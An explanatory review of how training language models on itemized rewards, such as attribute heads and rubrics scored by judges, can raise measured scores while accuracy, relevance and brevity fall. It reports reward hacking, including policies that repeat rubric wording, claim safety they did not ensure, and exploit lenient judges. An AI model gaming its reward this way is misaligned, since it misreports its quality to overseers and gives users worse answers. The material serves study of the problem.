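# How models trained on itemized rewards can get worse on qualities the rewards do not measure

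## Scoring answers attribute by attribute

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Scoring is easy in mathematics, where a program can check the final result, but a reply to a patient has no such check and can be accurate, complete, clear and brief to different degrees. Developers therefore often split "a good answer" into named qualities or checklist items, score each one, and train the model on the total, which is known as a decomposed reward. This training generally improves the model on the listed items. Sometimes the model also gets worse at something that isn't listed, such as factual accuracy or variety, while its scores on all the listed items still look good.

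### Training against a reward

In the vocabulary of the field, the model under training is the policy, and the same model before that training is the base model. For each prompt the policy writes an answer, a scorer returns a number (the reward), and the algorithm nudges the policy's parameters. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the goal that this whole family of methods shares as

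J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here τ is an answer, R(τ) is its reward, and E is the average over answers sampled from a policy with parameters θ. The formula includes only the probability of each answer under the policy and the reward that answer earns, so it leaves out any property of the answer that does not affect R.

The reward R is almost always a proxy. Developers want answers that people would judge good after careful reading, but they can't afford to pay people to read every answer a policy writes during training. Instead, they score answers with either a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human ratings, or a judge, which is a language model with instructions for scoring answers. The proxy is then subject to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

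Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic measurement of the effect, using models of the GPT-3 generation. They let one large reward model play the part of the humans, so that they could look up the "gold" score of any answer for free. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on the labels and then optimized policies against these proxies. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

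gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of a standard distance between probability distributions, the KL divergence) and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and beyond that point further training does harm. Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never turn down. Since it did turn down, ordinary noise can't be the whole explanation.

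This is a case of reward hacking, in which the trained reward goes up while the policy moves away from what the designers meant the reward to represent. It can happen without the model intending it.

### Attribute heads

Researchers decomposed rewards partly in the hope that a more explicit reward would be harder to hack. A reward model trained only on which of two answers people preferred can learn accidental patterns in the data, especially a preference for length. Because of this concern, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) had people rate answers on five attributes in *HELPSTEER*, each from 0 to 4. Correctness means that the answer includes all the pertinent facts and gets none wrong. Coherence is consistency and clarity. Complexity is the depth of expertise that the answer reflects, and verbosity is the amount of detail. The fifth attribute, helpfulness, is instead a rating of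 the answer overall.

Wang and colleagues called their list of five attributes "not exhaustive". They considered creativity and humor, which an earlier dataset had rated, but left them out, reasoning that these qualities help with writing a story but not with classifying a text, and might be unwelcome in a formal business setting. That choice is sensible for a general assistant, but it means that a reward built on these five attributes has no separate score for originality.

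The follow-up dataset, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, released, holds ratings of 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts, with at least three people rating each answer. To turn such ratings into a reward model, the team took a pretrained language model and added one small layer on top. The network reads the prompt and the answer and condenses them into a long list of numbers, and the added layer turns that list into five predicted ratings. Each of these outputs is an attribute head. For training a policy, the team combined three of the five heads with fixed weights:

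goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The rating guidelines include an example that shows the scale. The prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One answer, a long list of mostly sensible measures, has ratings of 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence, so its goodness would be 6.15. Another blames the eczema on a tainted soul and recommends spiritual guidance. Its ratings are 1, 0 and 3, for a goodness of 2.0. (In training, the heads' predictions take the place of the human ratings.)

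Correctness has the largest weight in that sum, but when Wang and colleagues used the sum to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, dropped from 0.6025 to 0.5629. Its score on MT Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 7.96 to 8.13. They suspected the format was the cause, because TruthfulQA is multiple-choice and few of their training prompts were. They may well be right, and this is one run on one test, but it at least shows that a head named "correctness" doesn't guarantee correctness everywhere.

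A separate group took the idea further. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 attribute heads. Five come from HelpSteer. The rest come from other datasets and include truthfulness, honesty, safety, code style, code readability and several ratings of overall quality. They fitted the heads by regression, minimizing the average of

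‖ wᵀ f(x, y) − r ‖²

where f(x, y) is the list of numbers into which the shared network condenses prompt x and answer y, r holds the ratings, and w holds the weights of the heads. An answer from one dataset has no ratings for the attributes of the others, so the fit skips those. The team froze the shared network and fitted only w. Every head is therefore a different weighted sum of the same numbers, and a feature that the shared network doesn't represent is out of reach for all 19.

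ArmoRM then needs one number from 19, and fixed weights seemed too rigid to its designers. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with algebra. So a second small network, the gating layer, looks at the prompt alone and produces 19 weights g(x), none negative, that add up to 1. The final reward is

R = g(x)ᵀ r′

with r′ standing for the 19 predicted ratings after a correction for verbosity. The gating layer learned its weights from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better.

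### Rubrics

Attribute heads apply the same few labels to every prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted and often specific to one prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that developers of production models increasingly build rubric-like criteria into training, though the reports only partly document the practice.

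Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard recipe. A strong language model, with a reference answer in view, writes a rubric for each prompt. During training a judge (they used GPT-4o-mini) decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. With cⱼ equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and wⱼ the weight of the criterion, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The aggregation is the rule that turns many verdicts into one number, and this weighted sum is the most common one.

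One of their medical prompts describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. A textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity that fast is risky, and the reference answer recommends about 150. The table applies a slightly abridged version of this prompt's rubric to two invented answers, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to their four categories.

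| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | yes | yes |
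| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | no | no |
| Warns about correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Total | | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Answer A earns 3.4 / 5.3 = 0.64 and answer B earns 5.0 / 5.3 = 0.94. Answer C is identical to B except for an extra paragraph about drug interactions that the model made up. None of the seven criteria concerns drug interactions, so C also earns 0.94.

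The sum also loses information about which attributes an answer meets. An answer that lacks only the explanation of the partial dose earns 0.87, and so does one that lacks only the use of the patient's values. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that different patterns of verdicts can receive the same reward.

Some rubrics include criteria with negative weights, for things an answer should not do. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adds the absolute value of the weight to the answer's score when the fault is absent. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall in their experiments, but the rating doesn't show how the criteria were combined.

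### How GRPO uses the number

Whatever the aggregation, the training algorithm receives one number per answer. A common choice of algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The older PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets by without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the rubric experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. Each answer then gets an advantage:

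advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the many named variants as GRPO with one or two parts swapped, such as using the median instead of the mean.

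Suppose the group for the bicarbonate prompt consists of A, B, C and a poor answer D, which applies the formula, shows the steps and recommends the full 780 mEq with no warning. D meets two criteria and earns 0.32. The advantages are about −0.27 for A, +0.90 for B, +0.90 for C and −1.52 for D, so the update strengthens B and C equally. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer the same credit. The update therefore reinforces the made-up paragraph as much as the correct dose.

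One such update doesn't necessarily do lasting damage. If made-up paragraphs appeared as often in weak answers as in strong ones, the updates for and against them would cancel out over many prompts. They don't cancel out when the unlisted fault tends to occur alongside listed merits.

### Why developers like itemized scores

Decomposition is appealing mostly for the practical reason that people can read the scores. Wang and colleagues, the ArmoRM team, imagine a reward model whose high score for an answer comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. Nobody would notice this from a single number, but with separate scores a developer could see the problem and fix it by setting the weight on length to zero.

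Itemizing can also make answers easier to judge. Gunjal and colleagues tested policies on 1,000 held-out medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench. A policy trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings scored 23.9%, and one trained with prompt-specific rubrics scored 35.9%. HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, which favors rubric-trained policies, but in a separate experiment these policies also improved on multiple-choice science questions, which are graded without rubrics.

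*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The separate verdicts showed a difference that the average could not: criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some factual ones stayed unmet.

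### What the scores can get wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics are easier to interpret and control than a single overall rating, but stress that rubric rewards "remain proxy objectives". They distinguish two ways such a reward can mislead.

Judge error occurs when a judge credits an answer for a criterion the answer doesn't meet. Shan and Shao describe policies that learn to repeat the rubric's wording, for example by claiming to have ensured safety without doing so. A judge that accepts such a claim has misapplied a criterion already in the rubric, so better judges reduce this error and a perfect judge would eliminate it. Mahmoud and colleagues detect it by giving the same answers and rubric to stronger judges and looking for disagreement.

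Every verdict on answer C is correct, so a perfect judge would also give it 0.94. C falls short on an unmeasured quality, which is something the designers want but no criterion or attribute scores. To find such cases, Mahmoud and colleagues compare strong judges given the rubric with strong judges shown only the answers and asked to choose the better one overall.

Scores can also overlap, and a perfect judge would not fix that either. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness are highly correlated. ArmoRM has two heads for helpfulness, from two datasets, as well as heads for correctness and truthfulness. Its designers considered correctness and truthfulness quite similar but kept them separate because different raters had followed different guidelines. If several such scores improve together, a developer may mistake one improvement, counted several times, for broad progress.

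## Why training on some qualities can cost others

Answer C in the bicarbonate example kept its made-up paragraph because no criterion penalized it. That explains how a fault can survive training, but not why an unscored quality would become worse than it was in the base model. One possible reason is that qualities compete for the limited room in an answer and the policy's limited capacity to learn, so using more of either for the scored qualities leaves less for the others. Economists developed this argument about human employees long before chatbots were trained.

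### Paying for part of a job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a principal who wants work done and an agent who divides attention among several tasks. They began with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and skill in writing and speaking. Both can be right, because a bonus raises total work and also moves attention toward the task that earns it.

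In the simplest version of the model, the agent's cost depends only on total attention, so more attention to one task makes attention to any other task more costly. The best bonus can then be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if those get no attention at all. Any bonus for punctuality draws all of the contractor's attention to punctuality, so a flat fee works better. (The model assumes that contractors willingly do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and don't mind how they divide it.)

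The conclusion changes if the tasks help each other. For a teacher with one measured and one unmeasured task, the formula for the best bonus on the measured task has the numerator

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete and the bonus for the measured task should shrink, possibly below zero. If C₁₂ is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, and the bonus should grow. The theory therefore implies that rewarding one quality harms another when the two compete, but not in every case, and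 some pairs of qualities in a chatbot's answers surely compete more than others.

### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a version of this problem for AI. The designer cares about L attributes of the world, and utility U increases with each of them. The reward depends on only J of these attributes. A constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, and the optimizer raises the reward as far as the constraint allows.

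If this process converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one the reward includes, and get a higher reward, so the process would not have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer wants ad revenue, good engagement, diverse content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, for example, that the four attributes start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18, and that none can fall below zero. As the optimizer raises the first two at the expense of the others, utility can rise to 20, which it reaches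 when all four are at 5. But the optimizer continues until they are at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and utility drops to 14.1. Utility rises and then falls, as the gold score does in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

The loss stops there only because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited: for any utility level, however low, fully optimizing a fixed incomplete reward ends at or below that level if two conditions hold. The first is that at least one attribute the reward omits can fall low enough. The second is that going far enough in any direction leads to states of the world that are either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.) Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to ensure the second condition.

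Few qualities of a single answer can get worse without limit, as the second condition requires. Accuracy, for example, can hardly fall further once every statement in an answer is false. The theorem also describes optimization carried to its limit, and developers stop training well before that. The predicted rise and fall is more relevant to chatbots, and it does not require unlimited loss.

They also propose two remedies. The first is to have the optimizer hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable reward would be a gain in utility. This is hard because the designer would have to protect a large set of attributes without knowing all of them. The second is to change the reward during training, so that at each step it covers the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource used. In the recommendation example, the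 sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so the starting sensitivities are 0.25, 0.125, 0.083 and 0.083. The designer should therefore reward revenue and engagement first, and stop once all four attributes reach 5, where their sensitivities are equal. The reward that led to a final utility of 14.1 was a good choice at the start and did harm only because the designer never changed it.

The guarantee holds if the optimizer changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates and lowers unmentioned attributes only to raise mentioned ones. If the optimizer might destroy unmentioned attributes for almost no gain, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. The designer also has to know how much each unmentioned attribute currently matters. In the recommendation example, these attributes include community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely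 hard to measure.

### Effort under a partial evaluation

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument more directly to model training. It assumes that an answer has N qualities and that the evaluation covers only K of them. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. Quality i depends only on the effort eᵢ spent on it, so qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ), and gᵢ has diminishing returns. The designer values the total Σ wᵢqᵢ, where wᵢ is the true weight of quality i.

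"Effort" here can stand for anything scarce, such as computation. Wang and Huang don't claim that a model literally makes these choices. They assume only that its behavior looks as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of qualities with the following effective weights:

covered quality: w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

uncovered quality: w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the weight of quality i in the evaluation. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of behavior that the evaluation drives. The rest follows the designer's real wishes, to the extent that the model has learned them. In principle, developers could estimate λ by comparing how a model behaves with and without evaluation.

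At the policy's best allocation, a little more effort must bring the same return wherever it goes, since otherwise moving some effort would help. This is the first-order condition:

w̃ᵢ gᵢ′(eᵢ) = μ for every i

The ideal allocation satisfies the same condition with the true weights wᵢ in place of w̃ᵢ and a different constant. The ratio of the two weights therefore determines which qualities gain effort and which lose it. Wang and Huang call this ratio the distortion index:

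Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ / wᵢ

The ratio equals λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a covered quality and 1 − λ for an uncovered one. Since rᵢ is positive, uncovered qualities always have the lowest ratio.

The proof then needs one more step. Suppose an uncovered quality received at least as much effort as in the ideal allocation. Every covered quality has a higher ratio, so each would have to receive more than its ideal amount. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible. Each uncovered quality must therefore receive less effort than it ideally should. (This version assumes that the first bit of effort on any quality is extremely productive, so that no quality gets zero.)

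Suppose a policy has an effort budget of 3 to divide among three qualities. Each quality has a true weight of 1 and equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation scores two of them with weight 1 and drives 80% of behavior (λ = 0.8), so the effective weights are 1, 1 and 0.2. The optimal effort on each quality is proportional to the square of its effective weight, so the policy divides its effort in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.04.

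| Quality | Effective weight | Ideal effort | Policy's effort | Ideal quality | Policy's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored (first) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Scored (second) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Unscored | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Total | | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.67 |

Both scored qualities are 21% above their ideal level, and the unscored one is 76% below it. The true total is 11% below its ideal level. A developer who sees only the two scores would conclude that the policy is doing better than the ideal.

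The size of the loss depends heavily on λ. If the evaluation drives only 20% of behavior, the same calculation gives an unscored quality 15% below its ideal level and a true total only 0.5% below its ideal level. The theorem guarantees some loss, but it can be negligible.

Wang and Huang suggest using the distortion index as a forecast. If developers can inspect a reward model's formula, they can differentiate it to compute the weights rᵢ. They can then estimate the true weights from experts or users, rank the qualities by Dᵢ, and watch those with the highest and lowest values. The reward-lens software implements the index, but comes with no reported test of it in training.

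One of their rules for reading the index is wrong, however. They state that a covered quality receives more than its ideal effort exactly when Dᵢ is above 1, but in the example both scored qualities have an index of exactly 1 and still receive 47% more than their ideal effort. The rule can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the evaluation gives the two scored qualities weights of 5 and 1.25. Their indices are then 4.2 and 1.2, but the policy puts 2.77 units of effort into the first and only 0.23 into the second, which is less than a quarter of the second quality's ideal effort. An index is informative only when compared with the indices of the other qualities competing for the same budget.

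### The base model is missing from the theorem

All of these losses are relative to an ideal allocation. The theorem doesn't involve the base model, so it can't show that training makes anything worse.

Suppose the base model puts 2.9 units of effort into the first scored quality and 0.05 into each of the other two. Its qualities are then 1.70, 0.22 and 0.22, for a true total of 2.15. Training moves it to the allocation in the table, which raises the true total to 2.67 and even raises the unscored quality from 0.22 to 0.24. The theorem holds for this policy, which still puts less effort into the unscored quality than the ideal policy would, but most people would call the training a success. An unscored quality gets worse only if the base model put more effort into it than the trained policy does. This is plausible if other training has already made the base model fairly accurate and concise,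 but it is an assumption and not part of the proof.

Wang and Huang also hold the budget fixed, but training can make a model more capable overall, which is like increasing the budget. In the example, if the split of effort stays the same, a budget of about 3.8 would bring the true total back to 3, but it would take a budget of 51 to bring the unscored quality back to 1. General progress can therefore restore the total long before it restores the neglected quality, and an overall rating of answers may look fine in the meantime.

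Finally, qualities may support one another, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of a negative C₁₂. A policy that learns to work through a dose calculation to meet a listed criterion may also make fewer unlisted errors. Wang and Huang acknowledge that uncovered qualities can "free-ride" in this way. They say that some under-investment remains as long as the overlap is imperfect, but their proof doesn't cover this case, because each quality in the proof depends only on the effort directed at it.

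The theory therefore gives a reason to look for losses, but only before-and-after measurements can show that they occurred. Researchers have found such losses in models trained with rubrics.

### Do more tools mean less coverage?

Wang and Huang's boldest claim concerns agents, meaning models that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. They argue that the share of qualities an evaluation covers falls toward zero as the number of tools T grows. Each tool adds at least one quality (did the model use it correctly?), and so does each pair of tools that interact (did the output of one go properly into the other?). If a fixed fraction α of all pairs interact, the number of qualities is at least

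N(T) = T + α × T(T − 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. If covering each quality costs some minimum amount, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than T², then K/N tends to zero.

For example, with α = 0.5 and two checks per tool, 10 tools have at least 32.5 qualities and 20 checks, so coverage is at most 62%. With 100 tools, there are at least 2,575 qualities and 200 checks, so coverage is at most 8%.

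The algebra is correct, but the result depends on how one counts qualities. Wang and Huang justify a positive α by saying that a multi-tool agent would be pointless if its tools never interacted. That rules out zero interaction, but it doesn't show that the interacting fraction stays constant as tools are added. If each tool interacts with only five others, however many tools there are, the number of qualities is 3.5T, and two checks per tool cover 57% of them at any scale. Wang and Huang concede elsewhere that N depends on how the analyst divides up quality, but reply that the main theorem needs only K < N. That is true, but the tool argument needs N to grow at a particular rate.

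Counting what an evaluation covers is just as difficult. A single check of the final result can detect mistakes in many pairs of tools. For instance, a program will often fail its test if any step went wrong. Wang and Huang answer that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so K = 1. By that standard, a rubric with seven criteria also has K = 1, because the training algorithm receives only the weighted sum. Their main theorem, though, uses a different notion of coverage. It counts a quality as covered if it has a positive weight in the evaluation, and a score for the whole result can put positive weight on many qualities.

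If the claim is correct, giving the same base model more tools should make its quality on unevaluated dimensions decline more. Experiments could test this, but Wang and Huang leave them to future work.

### Proxies that stop tracking the target

The models so far assume a fixed budget. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers an explanation that doesn't need one. Designers choose a proxy because, in the behavior they have seen, it correlates with what they want. Optimization then produces behavior they have not seen, where that correlation may not hold.

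One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars imitate ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while other cars waited indefinitely. The true reward, which reflects the goal of short commutes, fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so observing their driving would not have revealed the flaw in the proxy.

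Rubrics may fail in the same way. Among a base model's answers, the ones that explain a dose clearly may also tend to be accurate, so a criterion that rewards clear explanation also indirectly selects for accuracy. Training may then lead the policy to a style of answer, rare before training, that explains the dose clearly but contains many made-up facts.

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, greater than zero, over the behavior of the base policy. They speak of reward hacking only when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Their comparison is thus with the starting point, which is the comparison missing from Wang and Huang's theorem. They also prove a lower bound:

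true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average ratio of a behavior's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, minus 1, where the average is over the new policy's behavior.

Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and proxy scores follow a bell curve. A policy that keeps only the better-scoring half of the base policy's answers makes each of them twice as likely, so χ² is 1. The proxy gain is 0.80, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. A policy that keeps only the top 1% has a χ² of 99 and a proxy gain of 2.67, but the bound drops to −4.1. The true reward may still rise, but a correlation of 0.8 no longer rules out a fall, even though the proxy gain is much larger.

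The formula suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the reward. Developers already use a similar penalty, the KL divergence, which grows more slowly for answers that were very unlikely under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two on a language model, using a large reward model's score as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues had done. The base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with the χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between repeated KL runs (0.27), so the result is stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing χ² over KL. Both penalties improved on the base policy by much less than the loss they prevented.

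Penalties like these work by limiting optimization. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy containing very little information about what the designer wants can still improve on the starting point if it is optimized to the right degree. They don't show how to find that degree, and their starting point resembles an untrained network rather than a capable base model. They also prove that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information. The basic version of that theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about similar outcomes. This describes reward models poorly, and the paper relaxes the assumption only in a special case. It also notes that most reward hacking reported so far has been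 benign.

A follow-up to the work on correlated proxies takes a more cautious approach. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as it can under the worst of them. This sounds like a contest between the policy and an adversary, but the adversary's best choice has an exact formula, so the method reduces to maximizing

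r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

This expression is a somewhat tighter lower bound on the true gain. For the two policies above, it gives 0.28 instead of 0.25 and −3.6 instead of −4.1.

In five environments, including a language-model task, the new method had better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and competitive results on the true reward. The true-reward results are more informative, because the method optimizes the worst case. Developers have to choose r in advance, without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose the value that gave the best worst-case result. They point out that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their penalty using the true reward, which developers can't do in practice.

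Liu and colleagues also tested a version that more closely resembles a rubric. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. This assumption helped when the list of features was right. When the evaluation included features missing from the list, this version performed worse, while the general method's performance barely changed. Allowing for mistaken weights therefore doesn't protect a policy against a missing feature. They did not run the weighted-sum version on the language-model task, where the proxy and the true reward were each a single score.

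## Rubric scores that rise while accuracy, relevance and brevity fall

Mahmoud and colleagues made the most detailed before-and-after measurements of models trained with rubrics. Most of their experiments use medical and science questions. The same three judges usually preferred the trained model to its base model when they compared the two with the rubric, but usually preferred the base model when they compared them without it.

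### Two comparisons

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. It trained with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics had about 26 criteria per prompt and came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models.

Medicine and science each had two training runs, identical except for the judge that supplied the reward. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) took no part in training and served as the reference. The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes were giving credit that wasn't earned. In science, it wrongly credited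 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel for both of their checks. They measured judge error by comparing the panel's verdicts with the training judge's, and looked for gaps in the rubric by comparing the panel's preferences with and without it.

The panel is made of language models, so it was also tested against medical and science experts who had marked criteria as met or unmet. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80, so by this test it was as good as the panel. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

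### Judge error under a weak judge

Every 25 training steps, the team listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They then calculated the "exploitation rate", the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. When larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

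A rising rate can overstate the problem. Answers vary from one sample to the next, so some criteria are newly credited by luck, and these make up a larger share of new credits once real progress slows. The rewards are better evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end.

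HealthBench scores followed a similar course. They rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain (not a quarter, as the paper says). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The weak judge tended to err by giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement, for a claim the answer only implied, or for a claim that was related to the required one but different. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

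Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show the harm from judge error more directly by deliberately introducing the error. In some runs, they added a bonus to the reward for answers that contained self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training on medical prompts, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

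### The same judges without the rubric

The medical run with the strong judge is the best test of the rubric itself, because judge error was small. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final model with the base model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the final model on 85.8% when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged without it.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The table shows the averages, along with the changes when the same two models answered HealthBench prompts.

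| Dimension | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Each of the three judges rated the trained model higher on completeness but lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

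The judges' preferences under the rubric also barely predicted which whole answer they preferred without it. On 432 of the 500 prompts, a majority of the panel picked a winner both with and without the rubric. Of these prompts, the majority without the rubric preferred the base model on 82% of those where the majority with the rubric preferred the trained model, and on 86% of those where it preferred the base model.

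Mahmoud and colleagues gave these judges no rubric, but did instruct them to "pay special attention to factual correctness" and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had the judges rate conciseness and relevance. Judges with a different prompt might have forgiven the longer answers more readily, so the 78.4% depends partly on what the team chose to value. Still, most people who ask a medical question would probably share those values.

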